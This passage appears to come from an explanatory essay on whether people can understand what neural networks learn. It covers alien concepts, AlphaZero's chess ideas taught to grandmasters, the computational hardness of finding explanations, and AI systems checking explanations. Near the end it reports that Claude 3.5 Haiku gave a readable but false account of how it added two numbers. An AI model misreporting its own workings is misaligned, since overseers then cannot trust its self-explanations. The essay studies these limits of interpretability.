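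An explanation can be shorter if it doesn't have to be exact, as in Søgaard's trade-off between accuracy and brevity. Even a network that wasted nothing could have a short explanation that was right about most of what the network did, but that explanation might be too rough for someone who needed a guarantee about every possible output.

### Concepts that people lack

A short explanation could still be meaningless to its readers, as a one-line theorem about prime numbers would be to a rat. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that a network uses concepts people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort or a good teacher. Others, which the two writers call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into terms people could understand. If a network relied heavily on alien concepts, better tools for reading it would not help, because researchers would find the right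 parts but have no terms to describe what they represent.

They call the hope that this doesn't happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that its knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have unlimited time, notes, tools and well-written explanations. The writers think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true. They don't argue that either form is true, and they ask others to prove or refute the two forms.

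The idea behind the principle comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps, in the same way, any mind that can explain things in general can understand the explanations of any other such mind. But the universality of computers guarantees only that people can follow the steps of a process, which is much easier than understanding it. A person with a pencil could carry out Deep Blue's calculations for 1,100 years and arrive at the right move without knowing why it was good.

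The principle is also imprecisely worded. The strong form depends on a complexity class that nobody has defined. If the class were defined as "whatever people can understand", the principle would be trivially true. The weak form depends on how researchers measure "most". They might explain 95% of the variation in a model's behaviour and still not understand the rare answers that worry them.

AlphaZero learned to play chess without learning from people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from the activity in its network. AlphaZero had evidently arrived at much the same ideas as human players, presumably because those ideas help to win games. This counts against the view that a machine's concepts are bound to be alien. But a search for human concepts can't reveal other kinds,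 and AlphaZero plays better than any human, so it may also have concepts that people lack.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

To look for the rest, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the program's plans. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and recorded the network's activity at each step. They then searched for a short list of weights *v* that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

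*v* · (activity on the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activity on the rejected line)

Suppose the activity at each step consists of only two numbers. On the preferred line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and on the rejected line they are (2, 5) and then (1, 6). The list *v* = (1, 0) passes, because 3 is more than 2 and 4 is more than 1. Whatever the first number represents is therefore a possible reason for the plan. The researchers treated each such list as a candidate concept.

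The researchers next took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, trained it on positions that illustrated a candidate concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games.

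They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

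| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the count beginners learn. The sacrifice leaves White better off if Black's pawn is on h6 but losing if it is not. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what the pawn on h6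 made possible. They now knew why the move worked and what would stop it from working, which is much of what understanding requires.

The experiment was small, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group. They solved different puzzles before and after studying the solutions, and the later ones may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to look for odd moves, though the researchers think experts at this level do so anyway. On the other hand, the results could understate what the players learned. According to the preprint, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles and then chose another.

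A deeper limitation is that the method produces no written description of a concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the positions illustrating a concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may miss some of its depth. A grandmaster could get better at the puzzles without being able to say what they had learned, as people learn to ride a bicycle but can't explain how they balance.

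The study shows that human players can learn some machine ideas that go beyond ordinary human play. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn. Many of the rest were probably familiar or useful in just one position, but some could have been alien to human players. The concepts the researchers kept combined elements that players already knew separately, in situations where players following human principles would avoid them. AlphaZero seems to give more weight to space and active pieces than human players do, and less to material. Players can adopt these priorities without learning to think in a fundamentally new way.

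### The cost of finding an explanation

Even if every network had an explanation in familiar terms, finding it might take too long. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to answer simple questions about a model's decisions. In one of their examples, a program rejects a paper submitted to a journal, and its author asks for the smallest change that would have got it accepted.

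Suppose the program considers 100 yes-or-no features of each paper. If it is a single unit that adds up weights, we can easily find what to change by ranking the features by how much changing each would help, then changing them from the top until the paper passes. This can fail in a network with several layers, because features interact like the switches in the hallway, where the effect of each depends on the other. Trying every way of changing ten of the 100 features would mean testing about 17 trillion papers.

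Barceló and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete for multilayer networks. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if people can quickly check a proposed reason for answering "yes", where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the question is whether ten changes would be enough, anyone can check a proposed set of ten by running the program again. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, because a quick method for answering one of them would give a quick method for every question in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

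Another kind of explanation is hard even to check. The journal might tell the author that any paper with more than ten pages and small type is rejected, whatever its other features. Verifying this by brute force would require running the program on every combination of the other 98 features, or about 3 × 10²⁹ papers. Barceló and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no quick method can check such explanations for all multilayer networks. A false explanation may be easier to expose, since a single accepted paper with eleven pages and small type would refute it.

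In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) obtained similar results for the search for circuits, which are sets of neurons inside a network that can reproduce its output on their own. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists for a single input is NP-complete, and finding one that works for all inputs is, as far as anyone knows, harder still. The problem remains hard in networks with fewer layers. Under standard assumptions, there is also no fast method that reliably finds a circuit close in size to the smallest one.

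Some useful questions are much easier to answer. Adolfi and colleagues describe a quick way to find a circuit that works on a given input and contains at least one neuron it needs. The method is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still include many neurons that do nothing useful. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another is also quick. This fits recent research, in which labelling neurons has gone much better than explaining how they work together.

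These results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a quick method that works for every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights to fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network with three units. Engineers now train networks with trillions of weights, because they don't need the best possible weights and their networks are not the hardest cases. Interpreting trained networks may also be easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that helps, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They add that their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

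Computational hardness is also a poor basis for mysterianism, because it limits machines as much as people. McGinn thought another kind of mind might find the answer easily, but if a search is too long for any computer, no other mind will find the answer that way either. And the theorems measure a different difficulty from the one people have with networks. By this standard, a decision tree with a billion branches is easier to interpret than a small network because a computer can answer questions about it quickly, even though nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of interpretability isn't definitive.

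### Physics that no physicist can follow

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, worries about a more practical limit. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the journalist Grace Huckins about science that predicts without understanding. In the excerpt, Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon solve physics problems in ways that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. According to The Living Library, the book's examples include AI tools that help scientists design drug candidates and help paralysed people speak again.

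A patient who can speak again may not mind that nobody knows exactly how the tool works, but a physicist who wants to know why something happens gains much less from a correct answer alone. Krenn's worry would apply even to a solution made of a million ordinary steps, without any alien concepts or incompressible networks.

But Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools themselves, could break such solutions into chunks that people can manage. People already deal with anything too large for one mind this way. Nobody knows every part of an airliner, but one engineer understands the fuel pump, another understands the engine well enough to know what it needs from the pump, and a third can design a wing knowing only the engine's weight and thrust. This works because each part has a simple description that the other engineers can rely on. A solution in which every step depended on the details of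 every other step would not divide up this way.

A machine's ideas may also be harder to teach to scientists than to chess players. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Explanation matters less in chess, where a grandmaster can win with an idea they can't put into words.

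### When only a machine can check

Suppose an AI system explains a network in chunks, and only another AI system can check the whole explanation. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, far too many to do by hand. Some philosophers and mathematicians doubted that this was a proof in the usual sense. But people could understand why those cases were sufficient, and they could inspect the program that checked them.

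If an AI checker is itself a large network, nobody can inspect it in the same way, so people would have to trust its record. A good record on explanations that people can verify may not carry over to those they can't. A readable explanation can also be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. A schoolchild could follow that explanation, but researchers had to look inside the model to find out that it was wrong.

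People could check some of the work themselves. If an explanation has 10,000 chunks and one in 20 is wrong, a team that checks 100 at random has a 0.6% chance of finding no errors. If only one chunk is wrong, the team will miss it 99 times out of 100. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable test of an account of what a model usually does, but a poor test of an argument that it will never do something dangerous, because one wrong step can invalidate that argument.

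Whether such an explanation gives people understanding depends on what they can do with it. If a researcher can use it to correctly predict which change to the network will stop it from inventing facts, they understand something about the network, even if a machine found the explanation and checked most of it. A researcher who can say only that a second AI system approved the explanation is like Beisbart's scientist, who trusts that a friend knows where the party is.
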